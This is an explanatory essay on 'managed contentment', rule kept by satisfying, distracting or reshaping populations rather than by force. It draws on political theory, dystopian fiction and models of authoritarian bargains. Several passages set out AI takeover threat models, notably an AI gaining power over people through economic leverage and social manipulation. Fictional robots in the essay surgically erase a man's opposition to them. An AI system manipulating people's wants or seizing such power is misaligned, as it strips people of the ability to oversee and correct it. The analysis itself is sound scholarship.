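# Managed contentment: how satisfied populations might stop wanting power back

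## What rule by contentment is and how it differs from rule by force

Managed contentment is rule that lasts because people are satisfied, distracted or dependent, or have had their desires changed, and so do not seek power. Coercive rule lasts because rulers use or threaten force to override what people want. The idea of managed contentment is older than computers, but artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more important, because a ruler with very capable machines might be able to keep a whole population comfortable without giving it any say.

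In a hypothetical country of ten million people, an AI system sets the taxes, allots hospital beds, decides court cases, writes the school curriculum and negotiates with other countries. It does all this well. Nobody is poor, crime is rare, and every evening each viewer gets a new film made to their taste. Parliament still meets twice a year and approves whatever the system sends it. Citizens can legally found a party to return these decisions to people, and the police would not interfere. The last such party closed some years ago because too few people were willing to serve on its committee.

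A neighbouring country might have the same kind of system but imprison the founder of that party. From outside, the two countries would look alike, with no marches, strikes or petitions in either. This absence of political challenge, whatever people privately think, is called quiescence. Only the second country relies on police to maintain it, and if they stopped, the party there might have members within days.

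### Disempowerment

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence the decisions and institutions that shape their lives and future. Whether the comfortable country is disempowered depends on what power means. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two meanings in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the ability to do a broad range of things, especially those that make up a flourishing life.

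Power-over does not always disempower the person subject to it. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the sake of the players' skills and careers. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate. He also names two ways of losing power. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good day-to-day life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful projects. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

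By these definitions, nobody in the comfortable country is incapacitated, and people there may have more power-to in their private lives than anyone has today. But they are almost completely disenfranchised. They see no sign of this in daily life, because the things that would normally alert a person to a loss of power, such as hunger, fear or a locked door, are missing.

People do not lose power merely by handing over decisions. They delegate to surgeons, pilots and central banks, and mostly keep the means to replace them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish delegation from disempowerment by whether people can still challenge decisions, change the system's objectives and alter the arrangement. People can keep formal authority after losing real authority, as members of a parliament that meets only twice a year might. In their account, disempowerment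 becomes permanent when people have also lost every realistic way of restoring their influence, which can happen to a large and materially prosperous population.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) explains more formally why comfort does not cancel the loss of power. It models a person who takes advice from an AI "oracle", and measures disempowerment as the gap between what that person could have attained at the start and what is actually attained. The paper requires any measure of power to track a person's ability to change outcomes and to ignore luck, so someone who has only pleasant outcomes but can't alter any of them has little power. It also judges outcomes by what the person wanted at the start, so the gap does not close if the advice gradually teaches him to want less. This standard is open to dispute, since people do change their minds for good reasons,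 but a measure based on his later wants would show no loss in exactly the cases where the advice had been most effective at changing them.

Control is harder to define for humanity as a whole, which has no central authority and no agreed list of objectives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) therefore describes control at this scale as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future people live in. The ability to reset goals is important because a population might choose machine rule freely, understanding what it was choosing, and still lose control later if it could no longer choose anything else.

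### Coercion, manipulation and preference shaping

Rulers have many ways to secure compliance, and people confuse them in ordinary speech. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz classified them in 1970, and the social theorist Steven Lukes (2021) builds on their list in *Power: A Radical View*. They define coercion as securing compliance by threatening a person with deprivation. Force removes the person's choice. Under authority, he complies because he finds the command reasonable by his own values. Under manipulation, he complies because he does not recognise the source or exact nature of the demand.

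In the comfortable country, cutting the income of anyone who joined the party would be coercion, and padlocking its meeting hall would be force. If the system arranged each citizen's news so that every political campaign appeared to end in farce, that would be manipulation, in the broader sense of influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Bachrach and Baratz classed manipulation as a kind of force, apparently because a person cannot refuse a demand he does not know about. So on their view, a ruler who never threatens anybody may still be relying on something close to force.

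Preference shaping means changing what people want rather than giving them what they already want. Giving free concert tickets to people who already love music satisfies a preference without changing it. Preference shaping overlaps with manipulation but is not the same thing. A school that openly teaches children to love music shapes their preferences, and few would call that manipulative. Rational persuasion is harder to classify. Lukes finds no way to decide whether it is a form of power, because the persuader causes the change but the listener accepts the reasons for himself.

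### Three dimensions of power

Lukes's book, which grew out of a 1974 essay, is the standard account of how power can work without visible conflict. He describes three views of power, each broader than the one before.

The narrowest view identifies power by who wins open disagreements. Robert Dahl used it to study New Haven, Connecticut, in a book published in 1961. He went through decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, recorded who had made proposals, vetoed them or lost, and counted the successes and defeats. Different people prevailed on different issues, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Someone who applied his method to the comfortable country would find no power being exercised, because nobody there opposes anything.

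Bachrach and Baratz objected that the powerful can also keep an issue from coming to a decision. Lukes's best example comes from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did nothing until 1962. One activist recalled that the company's executives would agree that the pollution was terrible but never took a side. For years, US Steel's reputation was enough to keep the subject out of local politics. Crenson then compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

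Lukes adds a form of power that shapes what people want, so that no conflict arises. He calls it "the supreme exercise of power" to get others to have the desires one wants them to have. This need not involve exotic technology, he says, because control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing already shape desires to some extent. One of his examples is the Indian caste system, which even those at the bottom can appear to outsiders to accept. At various times, people whom the system ranked as Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which preached equality and offered a way out. Lukes takes this as evidence that power had produced their earlier acceptance.

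The political scientist Nelson Polsby, a critic of this view, wrote that an observer who may decide what people "really" want can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him. Lukes replies that the claim can be tested in principle, by showing that people would have thought or acted differently without the exercise of power and identifying the mechanism that stopped them. One possible source of evidence is how people behave when control loosens, and he mentions the reactions of Czechs in 1968. He concedes that such evidence will never be conclusive.

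The reply has merit, but it is harder to apply to the comfortable country. Crenson could compare Gary with East Chicago, and hardly anyone would dispute that people prefer not to be poisoned. If a system were worldwide, there would be nothing outside it to compare. It is also not obvious that everyone, left alone, would want a share in government, since many people in free countries find politics tedious. The caste example is limited too, because the conversions show that people's wants had been only partly shaped. If their wants had been fully shaped, nobody would have converted, and an observer could not easily have told the result from honest agreement.

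Lukes came to think that a person can be powerful by satisfying and advancing the interests of others. He therefore rejected his own 1974 definition, under which one party exercises power over another by affecting it in a manner contrary to its interests. Under that definition, an AI ruler that decided everything and gave people exactly what was good for them would exercise no power over them, which is hard to believe.

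### Desired dystopias

Researchers who study risks to humanity's long-term future call the worst form of rule by contentment an "unrecoverable dystopia". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists this as one of three ways humanity could permanently lose its potential, along with extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

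Ord divides such dystopias by how many of the people in them want them, and the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives illustrations of each kind:

- **Undesired dystopias**, which nobody wants. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. All of them hate it, and none dares to stop first.
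- **Enforced dystopias**, which only some want. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the famous fictional case, and North Korea is arguably a real one on a local scale.
- **Desired dystopias**, which most want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a world that hands its work over to digital minds until no conscious being is left, while its inhabitants go on insisting that their lives are worth living.

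Managed contentment belongs with the desired dystopias, but it doesn't fit the category perfectly, for two reasons. First, people who are merely distracted or dependent have stopped thinking about the system they live under, which is not quite the same as wanting it. Second, a contented society without power is not a dystopia by definition. According to the Forum's entry, the label depends on one's moral theory. Consider a world where everyone lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, but where something far better has become permanently impossible. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call that world a dystopia, while someone with more modest hopes might call it a triumph.

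Bostrom's example is also extreme, because its inhabitants feel nothing. The people in the comfortable country are conscious, and many are happy, so anything wrong with their situation must have another cause.

### Who would bring it about

A society could arrive at this condition by three routes, and they differ in who, if anyone, has a reason to keep people content.

An AI system might choose to rule by keeping people content. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain great power, and asks whether they would use force against people. He thinks this far from inevitable. Force invites retaliation, people might have other AI systems on their side, and nations often get what they want from each other more easily by trade than by war. AI systems could gain power over humans without violence, through economic leverage and social manipulation. But this reasoning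 applies only to systems within a certain range of ability. A weak system could not gain such power, and a very strong one would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human anger. The very strong system would therefore have no strategic reason to control people or to please them. People would stay comfortable under its rule only if its goals included human welfare.

Human rulers could also use AI to rule by contentment. Governments have always had some reason to keep their subjects satisfied, because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that AI could end this dependence. Human rulers might use the same tools as an AI ruler, but they would be mortal, would quarrel with each other, and would need the cooperation of some other people.

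It might also happen without anyone planning it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, but over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, and no one was ever in a position to decide whether that should happen.

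A population could also be kept content without anyone planning it. Suppose that companies compete to sell the most agreeable digital companion, ministries save money by letting software make decisions, and politicians win votes by promising less bother. Each step is sensible for whoever takes it, but together they could produce a comfortable country with no ruler whom anyone could petition or overthrow. Nobody would be protecting that comfort either, so it might disappear once competition stopped rewarding it.

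It is debatable whether this last case counts as "rule". Lukes allows that groups and institutions can exercise power without intending to or noticing, but only if they could have known the effects of what they were doing. He says cigarette companies held no power of life and death over smokers before anyone suspected the harm, but a drug company that could have discovered its product's dangers and didn't cannot plead ignorance. By that test, firms whose products drained people's interest in public life would be exercising power if they could have found out that this was happening.

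### Motive, capacity and opportunity

Sienicki and Sienicki use one symbol for people's present influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another for the probability that they keep that influence or eventually regain it. They give no actual figures for either, but a population could score low on the first and high on the second, as an occupied country with an active resistance does.

Recovery, meaning that people regain real influence after losing it, requires motive, capacity and opportunity. People have a motive when enough of them want influence and think it worth some trouble. They have the capacity when they can organise and know how to run what they take back. They have an opportunity when action can succeed, for example through an election that still counts or because a ruler depends on their work.

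Rulers who rely on force mainly take away people's opportunity to take power back. They ban opposition parties, watch public squares and jail organisers. The wish for change often survives this, and sometimes grows. Managed contentment weakens people's motive and capacity to take power back, and can leave the opportunity in place. Parliament could in principle still vote the system out, but enough members would have to want to, and the country would then need people who still knew how to do things like draw up a budget.

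The division is rough. Prison reduces capacity by destroying organisations, and people who have been afraid for long enough may stop hoping. Contentment can also need constant upkeep. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, whom Lukes quotes, observed that churches hold their faithful by tirelessly repeating the same arguments, and that the Church suffered incalculable losses when the French Revolution broke its connection with them.

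Actual regimes mix the methods, often in a single act. US Steel had made Gary prosperous, and a town that depends on one employer has reason both to be grateful to it and to fear its departure. In Baltimore, which Bachrach and Baratz studied, the mayor and business leaders responded to Black residents' demands with appointments, task forces and some welfare measures, which reduced discontent and also kept it out of politics. Those residents eventually gained political access through open struggle, including riots.

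## Engineered comfort in fiction and social criticism

Writers described rule by contentment long before the technology for it existed. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville imagined what oppression might look like in a democratic country, and found "despotism" and "tyranny" the wrong words for it. He pictured a crowd of equal people, each absorbed in family and small pleasures, under a mild "tutelary" power, or guardian, that provides for their security, arranges their enjoyments and manages their affairs. A parent does much the same to prepare children for adulthood, but this power would keep people children for good. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it imposes so many small, uniform rules that people find acting on their own initiative tiresome and gradually lose the habit.

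Tocqueville did not explain how such a government would treat someone who wanted to leave, or what would happen when something broke. Novelists have had to be more specific. Their stories can't show that such a society would work, since an author decides how everybody in a story behaves. These novelists also drew on common sources. John Farrell's *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (2023) traces much of what Huxley's *Brave New World* shares with an earlier Russian novel, Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, to H. G. Wells. E. M. Forster also wrote *The Machine Stops* partly in reply to Wells. The stories' disagreements are therefore more useful than their agreement, which counts for little.

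### What people receive and what they lose

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is set in a future where humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small six-sided room. Buttons bring food, clothes, music, hot baths and literature, and a screen connects the occupant to several thousand acquaintances. The main character, Vashti, gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music and hardly ever goes out. She has lost most of the use of her body and can't bear to experience anything first-hand. When she has to fly over the Himalayas, she complains that they give her no ideas and asks the attendant to cover the window. Each technician knows only one part of the Machine that supplies all this, and nobody understands the whole of it any longer.

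The losses are different in the World State of Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Its hatcheries grow babies in bottles and sort them into castes, from the Alphas, who manage things, down to the Epsilons, who do the simplest work. Recorded voices teach the children slogans in their sleep, and one character calculates that a slogan takes 62,400 repetitions to become a truth. Adults get light work, sport, casual sex, films they can feel as well as see, and *soma*, a drug that gives them a happy holiday from reality and leaves no headache. In exchange, they go without families, lasting love, religion, serious art and free scientific inquiry. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who run the world, openly calls this a sacrifice. When a visitor insists that *Othello* is better than the films, Mond agrees.

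In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), first published in *Astounding Science Fiction*, robots called humanoids remove the need for effort. They have orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over the cooking, driving and policing of a small town, then take away whatever might hurt someone: kitchen knives, sewing needles, footballs, and novels about unhappy people. The doors in the new houses have no knobs, because a robot will always be there to open them. A girl who had dreamed of being a great musician gives up the violin because she could never play as well as her new robot teachers.

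In Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), automation has taken away most people's usefulness. Engineers and managers run the United States with the help of a giant computer, EPICAC. Everyone else has a house full of appliances, but most can find work only in the army or in a public works corps nicknamed the Reeks and Wrecks. A visiting foreign ruler wants his guides to ask EPICAC what people are for.

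In *Brave New World*, Mond says the Controllers could easily cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours, and that they once tried it on the whole of Ireland. The result was unrest and a large increase in the consumption of *soma*. So they keep the working day at seven and a half hours, leave thousands of labour-saving inventions unused, and employ a third of the population in farming although factories could make all the food. The experiment is fictional, but Huxley's guess conflicts with the common picture of a population that needs only supplies and amusements to stay quiet. Rulers whose machines could do all the useful work would have to choose between inventing jobs, as Mond does, and accepting the idleness that makes Williamson's and Vonnegut's characters miserable.

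### Comfort as policy and comfort on demand

Huxley's Controllers planned their society and built it after a nine-year war and an economic collapse, when people would have accepted almost anything for a quiet life. Huxley expected real rulers to adopt similar methods. In an October 1949 letter to George Orwell, he praised *Nineteen Eighty-Four* but doubted that any government could rule by brutality indefinitely. He thought that within a generation rulers would find infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs more efficient than clubs and prisons, and would switch to them.

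Aldous Huxley's essays in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958) add a cause of contentment that needs less planning than the engineered comfort in his novel. He wrote that early champions of a free press expected propaganda to be either true or false, and did not foresee a media industry that dealt mostly in things neither true nor false but irrelevant, because they overlooked "man's almost infinite appetite for distractions".

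In Forster's story nobody plans anything, and the Central Committee only announces changes that the public already wants. One is the abolition of respirators, the breathing masks people need to visit the surface. This closes the last legal way out, but the only people who complain are a few lecturers who used to go up for material. They soon find that they can put together a lecture on the sea from other lectures on the sea. Forster blames these changes on humanity's desire for comfort and says the Committee no more caused them than kings caused wars.

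Williamson's humanoids spread through both planning and demand. Their inventor, Sledge, worked out how to introduce them with as little opposition as possible, and they arrive as a business offering free trials. Mr Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, comes home to find that his wife has accepted a trial. The humanoid has cleaned the house and done her hair, and she is delighted. Later he finds her crying because she hates them all, but by then nobody can send them away. Every household that took the trial had a good reason to, but people could refuse the humanoids only while most still wanted to accept them.

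The American critic Neil Postman made the contrast between Orwell and Huxley famous in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985). He wrote that Orwell feared people who would ban books, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one. In Postman's reading, Huxley's vision required no Big Brother. Economists later borrowed the titles of Orwell's and Huxley's novels for an experiment on censorship in China.

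This is a poor description of Brave New World. Mond's government has suppressed every book published before the 150th year of its calendar, closed the museums and blown up the monuments. Mond keeps the Bible in a safe and explains that people would find it shocking. Postman himself argued that television had turned news, politics and religion into entertainment without anyone ordering it to, which is much closer to Forster. The distinction matters in practice because people can at least try to remove a planner, but if the cause is what millions of people choose every evening, a reformer has to argue with the public about its own tastes.

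The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse took a position between these two. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he described rich industrial societies that absorb opposition by satisfying people. He thought particular interests benefited from this, but not that a group of conspirators ran these societies. He called a need "false" if those interests have imposed it on a person and it helps to keep toil, aggression and injustice going, even if the person is happy to satisfy it. In his view, most desires to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements recommend were false needs.

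Marcuse also described what he called repressive desublimation. Freud had used "sublimation" for the redirection of sexual energy into art, work and other socially valued activity. Marcuse thought that this energy can also feed discontent with a society that refuses to satisfy it. When people get easy, approved outlets for it, they feel freer and have less reason to protest. Huxley had already given Mond the same theory. Mond asks some students to imagine a pipe full of water under pressure, which releases one powerful jet if it is pierced once but twenty feeble fountains if it is pierced twenty times. The World State accordingly considers it bad form to sleep with only one person for four months.

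The two differ over art. Mond bans *Othello* because old and beautiful things might draw people away from new ones. Marcuse thought a ban unnecessary, because a society that sells the classics cheaply in drugstores has already made them harmless. The student rebellions of 1968 soon put his theory to an awkward test. They spread across much of the rich world, and many of the students were prosperous, sexually freer than their parents and carrying his books.

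### Force kept in reserve

In Huxley's *Brave New World*, Mond tells the students that one governs by sitting, never by hitting, and that his predecessors learned this through failure. The first Controllers tried to make everyone consume a fixed amount each year, and many people refused. Troops machine-gunned eight hundred followers of the simple life at Golders Green in London, and two thousand lovers of culture died in a gas attack at the British Museum. The Controllers turned to what Mond calls the "slower but infinitely surer" methods of conditioning only after these killings.

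Even after that, the state still uses some force. When the visitor John, called the Savage because he grew up on a reservation, throws a hospital staff's *soma* out of a window, the staff riot. The police calm them with *soma* vapour, anaesthetic pistols and a recording of a loving voice. Persistent dissenters are sent to live on islands. Mond, who nearly went himself, describes this as a reward because they will meet the most interesting people in the world. But he supposes that without enough islands he would have to put them all in the lethal chamber, so his mildness depends on there being few dissenters. Dissenters also have no right to exile. The Savage later asks to go to an island too, and Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment.

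Forster's society is comfortable but harsh. Officials examine every newborn and kill those who seem likely to grow strong, reasoning that an athlete would be unhappy in a small room. The penalty for serious disobedience is "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface, where the air is supposed to kill. The bones of people expelled after the Great Rebellion still lie around the exits as a lesson. When Vashti's son Kuno climbs out through an old ventilation shaft, the Machine's repair equipment drags him back. The Committee threatens him with Homelessness, but Vashti thinks the Machine has been merciful.

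*Player Piano* opens ten years after a war. Since then, the authorities have put down riots and jailed thousands of people under laws against sabotage. Vonnegut mentions this in passing, in a sentence about an engineer petting a cat.

The humanoids have no prisons and don't punish anyone. Sledge comes to regret inventing them and builds a weapon to destroy the central brain that controls them from a distant planet. The weapon fails, and the humanoids operate on him. He wakes up cheerful, with no memory of having made them. One of the robots says a brain tumour had given him hallucinations, including the irrational belief that he disliked the robots' orders. Underhill, who had helped him, sees the bandages. On the way home, Underhill says that he is perfectly happy and that nobody will need to operate on him.

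Underhill does what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which is publicly stating a preference one does not hold, usually under pressure. Anyone who surveyed the town would record two satisfied men, though surgeons had altered one and the other was terrified. Wherever rulers treat unhappiness as a fault to correct, people's reports of happiness are no longer evidence that they are happy.

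So none of these societies is as gentle as the hypothetical comfortable country, where the police would leave a new opposition party alone. Huxley's letter to Orwell is most convincing when read as a claim that conditioning reduces the number of people whom rulers must exile or gas. A government that has to deal with only a few hundred dissenters can treat them mildly.

### Collapse, revolt and permanence

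Tocqueville did not expect the mild, guardian-like government he described to last. He argued that people who have given up managing their own affairs will be bad at choosing who should govern them. They leave their dependence for a moment to elect a master and then go back to it. He thought a state that was republican at the top and ultra-monarchical everywhere else was a short-lived monster. The faults of the rulers and the incompetence of the ruled would ruin it, and the people would then either build freer institutions or submit to one man.

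Forster's Machine fails for a similar reason, though its first faults are small. Odd sighs spoil the music, the bath water stinks and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain at first, but the committee that takes complaints passes them to another committee, and after a while everyone gets used to the defects. Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the tune. Real anger begins only when the beds fail to appear, and even then people suspect that somebody is trying to make himself king. When the committee responsible for repairs admits that its own equipment needs repair, a famous lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently, and his audience applauds. The tolerance that kept the public quiet also kept anyone from noticing how serious the breakdown was. At the end Vashti's door opens on an ordinary hinge, with a tunnel to the surface beyond it, but she has no idea what to do, and only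 the exiles above ground survive.

In terms of motive, capacity and opportunity, this population gets its opportunity when it has no capacity left. In Williamson's story, by contrast, Underhill has a strong motive and some capacity, since he trained as an engineer, but no opportunity. Sledge built the central brain to protect its orders against human interference, and it blocks his own attempt to soften them. The humanoids know about his weapon all along and let him finish it because they can use the technology as a source of power. They make people happy because their orders require it, but their rule looks permanent and does not depend on anyone's contentment.

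Mond keeps Huxley's world stable partly by suppressing most research, including pure science, since any discovery might change something. To show that no freer arrangement could work, he tells the Savage about Cyprus, where the Controllers settled twenty-two thousand Alphas and left them to govern themselves. Nobody wanted the low-grade jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed nineteen thousand people. The survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond finds this convincing, but he is defending his own position, and the result proves less than he claims. His government had bred and trained the settlers to expect top jobs, which made them unfit to share out ordinary work, and then used their failure to justify its continued rule.

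Huxley was unsure whether such control would last. In the last chapter of *Brave New World Revisited* he saw no good reason for a thoroughly scientific dictatorship ever to fall, because it would educate people to love their servitude. But in the same chapter he allowed that young Americans who seemed to prefer television and hamburgers to liberty might fight for liberty if circumstances changed.

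Vonnegut is the only one of the four who shows a mass revolt. Paul Proteus, the manager of the works in the town of Ilium, has everything the system can give and is bored with it. His superiors order him to infiltrate a rebel group, the Ghost Shirt Society, and he ends up joining it. The rebels take Ilium and start smashing machines. According to LitCharts' guide to *Player Piano*, Pittsburgh and most other large cities hold out, and the rebels fail to blow up EPICAC. In the wreckage, Proteus finds a crowd cheering some men who have repaired a vending machine for an orange drink that hardly anybody likes. The men were wretched without work, and now they are happily rebuilding the machines that replaced them. They had wanted to be useful and had no other plan for running the country.

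### Who is entitled to object

All these writers can be accused of looking down on ordinary pleasures. Forster introduces Vashti as a "swaddled lump of flesh" with a face like a fungus, before she has done anything. Yet she says she has a good life, with friends, music and interesting work, and plenty of housebound people today would be glad to have her screen. Huxley treats his lower castes no better. The Savage thinks of them as maggots, and the reader learns little about how an Epsilon experiences a day. Postman was attached to print, and much of his case against television would sound like snobbery to someone who had never enjoyed long books.

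Mond makes this objection better than Huxley's critics do. He says that real happiness always looks squalid beside the compensations people invent for misery, and that contentment has none of the glamour of a struggle. The Savage replies that people need danger, poetry, goodness and sin, and that nothing in Mond's world requires enough sacrifice. When Mond points out that this means claiming the right to be unhappy, the Savage agrees. Mond then lists what else comes with that right, including hunger, typhoid, syphilis, cancer and torture, and after a long silence the Savage claims them all.

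In Huxley's *Brave New World*, the Savage and Mond disagree about whether a contented person can be degraded. The Savage says that a man who spends his life on pleasant vices is degraded even if he never suffers for it. Mond asks what position the man has been degraded from, since he is a perfect citizen by his own society's standards. The Savage, quoting Shakespeare, answers that a thing's value doesn't depend only on somebody wanting it. Mond thinks that is going rather far, and neither can prove the other wrong. In a later foreword, Huxley called it the story's most serious defect that the Savage may choose only between an insane life in Utopia and a primitive one in an Indian village. The book includes no society with medicine, comfort and elections, so the Savage's willingness to accept typhoid doesn't show whether freedom requires it.

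The second objection is about who has the authority to decide which needs are false. Marcuse wrote that individuals must ultimately answer for themselves, but only once they are free to do so, because an indoctrinated person's answer is not really his own. He added that no tribunal could justly claim the right to decide for them, which leaves nobody who can decide now. In 1970 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had acquired the right to say what other people's true needs were, and how he had escaped the indoctrination that affected everyone else. Lukes faced much the same complaint from Polsby, but he could reply that researchers might look for evidence of what people would have wanted otherwise, whereas Marcuse's test requires a free society that does not yet exist.

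Rulers can argue that people are mistaken about what they need as easily as critics can. In Williamson's story, Underhill says that he dislikes the humanoids, and one of them replies that he, like other humans, cannot tell good from evil and must therefore accept its total service. The humanoid shares Marcuse's premise but not his rule that no tribunal may decide what people need.

Some of the complaints in these books survive the objection because they don't depend on ranking anyone's pleasures. A reader can condemn what the humanoids did to Sledge without deciding whether engineering is a better pursuit than smiling in bed, because he had wanted something and they surgically removed that wish. A reader can likewise condemn a hatchery that stunts an embryo so that it will grow up to like dull work. Vashti is a harder case because nobody operated on her and, as far as the story shows, nobody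 deliberately lied to her about the Machine. She grew up among people who liked what she likes, and if that means her wants are not her own, the same might be true of anyone.

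## Buying political quiet with prosperity and services

Real governments have bought political quiet too, mostly with jobs, subsidies and clinics. Political scientists call this an authoritarian bargain, an implicit exchange of citizens' political influence for income, jobs or services. For many years Mexico's ruling party gave organised labour generous benefits, and the unions supported its restrictions on political freedom. The Gulf's oil monarchies have offered most of their citizens a similar bargain.

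No court can enforce a bargain that trades prosperity and services for political quiet, so a self-interested ruler keeps it only while breaking it would leave him worse off. *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, 2009) builds a small mathematical model of this exchange and tests it on dictatorships around the world.

### The price of acceptance

In the model, a ruler controls a sum of money, R. Economists call such money "rents" when it comes from controlling something valuable, such as an oil field. He would like to keep it all and set every policy to suit himself. But his N citizens might rise up, so he offers them transfers, S, and a policy, x, that may move some way toward what they want. They accept if

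u(S/N) + v(x) ≥ p × [u(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p) × v(d)

The left side is the value of accepting. The first term, u(S/N), is what a citizen gains from an equal share of the transfers, and v(x) is what the policy on offer is worth to him, on a scale where his ideal policy is worth 1.

The right side is the value of an uprising, which succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, the citizens divide all the rents, worth u(R/N) to each of them, and set their own policy, worth 1. If it fails, which has probability 1 − p, the transfers stop and the ruler imposes his favourite policy, d, worth v(d) to each citizen.

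The ruler then chooses the combination of S and x that meets the condition and leaves him best off. The richer he is, the less each extra dollar matters to him, so large rents make him more likely to pay in money and keep control of policy. A larger population makes him more likely to give up some of that control, because each dollar is spread over more people and buys less goodwill.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the price can vary. Suppose the ruler never compromises on policy, and his policy is worth nothing to the citizens. Total rents per head are 1. A citizen values an income of s at its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and values getting his own policy at w. Accepting the ruler's offer is then worth √s, and an uprising that succeeds with probability p is worth p(1 + w). The ruler pays just enough to make the two equal, which gives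 s = (p(1 + w))².

| Value of own policy (w) | Chance that a revolt succeeds (p) | Share of rents the ruler must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | nothing |
| 0 | 0.3 | 9% |

The choice of a square root affects the exact percentages but not the zero. Payments a ruler makes out of fear of revolt end when revolt becomes impossible, however rich he is and however much people want. Until then, the payments reflect power that citizens still have. Two populations might receive the same cheque every month, one because its ruler fears it and the other because its ruler is kind, but only the first has any hold over its ruler.

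The last row of the table shows that changing what people want is a substitute for paying them. If citizens stop caring about policy, the price falls from 36% of rents to 9%. The ruler would still owe the 9% because these citizens may still want the money. He would therefore gain by spending up to 27% of rents on schooling, entertainment or persuasion that made them stop caring about policy. How far anyone can change what people want is a separate question, but a ruler has a financial motive to try.

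Suppose next that AI makes the country a hundred times richer, with p still at 0.3 and w at 1. The ruler has to pay only about 11% of rents, but each citizen gets 30 times as much as before, which could look like a golden age. If AI also cuts the chance of a successful revolt to 1%, the payment falls to about a thirtieth of what people received when the country was poor.

The model leaves out any punishment for failed rebels beyond the loss of their transfers, and adding one would lower the price of political quiet further. It also leaves out any concern the ruler might have for his citizens. A ruler who cared about them even slightly might keep paying them at p = 0, and in a very rich economy this would cost him little.

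### The test on 80 states

Desai and colleagues tested the model on 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999, including countries that held elections but fell short of full democracy. They measured transfers by public spending per head on health, education and welfare, and policy concessions by a standard index of political rights. They used non-tax revenue as a proxy for rents, and an index of revolutions, ethnic wars and other breakdowns as a proxy for the danger of an uprising.

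If rulers give people money in place of political influence, the same conditions should often push welfare spending and political rights in opposite directions, and they did. States with 10% more non-tax revenue per head spent about 2% more per head on welfare and allowed slightly fewer political rights. Where more of the population was in the labour force, and so competing for public jobs and services, states spent less on welfare and allowed more rights. Among the most democratic countries, extra non-tax revenue had no clear effect on rights.

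The model's prediction about danger did worse. A ruler who faces a likelier revolt should offer more rights and more welfare, but the unstable states expanded rights and cut welfare. Unrest may have drained their budgets. The military spending results also fit the model poorly. A stronger army should make revolt less likely to succeed and so reduce what the ruler has to offer, but states with bigger military budgets spent more on welfare. The study therefore supports the idea of a trade between money and influence better than the idea that rulers offer more when they fear revolt more.

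The trade also did not hold everywhere. In the Middle East, welfare spending fell as regimes became freer, but in East Asia spending and freedom at first rose together. When the researchers compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of extra revenue on welfare spending fell by more than half, and its effect on rights was no longer statistically significant. The researchers say in their introduction that the bargain tends to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships, but their detailed results are milder. Even the most brutal regimes spent more on welfare when they had more revenue, although in those regimes revenue was not linked to rights.

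The results offer only weak evidence about whether rulers can change what citizens want. If a nationalist ideology made people care less about having a say, rulers who relied on one should have been able to grant fewer rights and spend less on welfare. Nationalist regimes did allow fewer rights, but they spent more on welfare than others. This doesn't support the idea, but it doesn't refute it either, because a party's platform is a poor measure of what citizens want. The study also didn't measure whether citizens who received more were politically quieter.

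### What oil money buys

Oil states come closest to a natural test, because their rulers' income depends very little on citizens' work. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. An analysis pooling 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. The effect seems to have begun only in the 1970s, and studies disagree about whether oil also helps democratic governments last.

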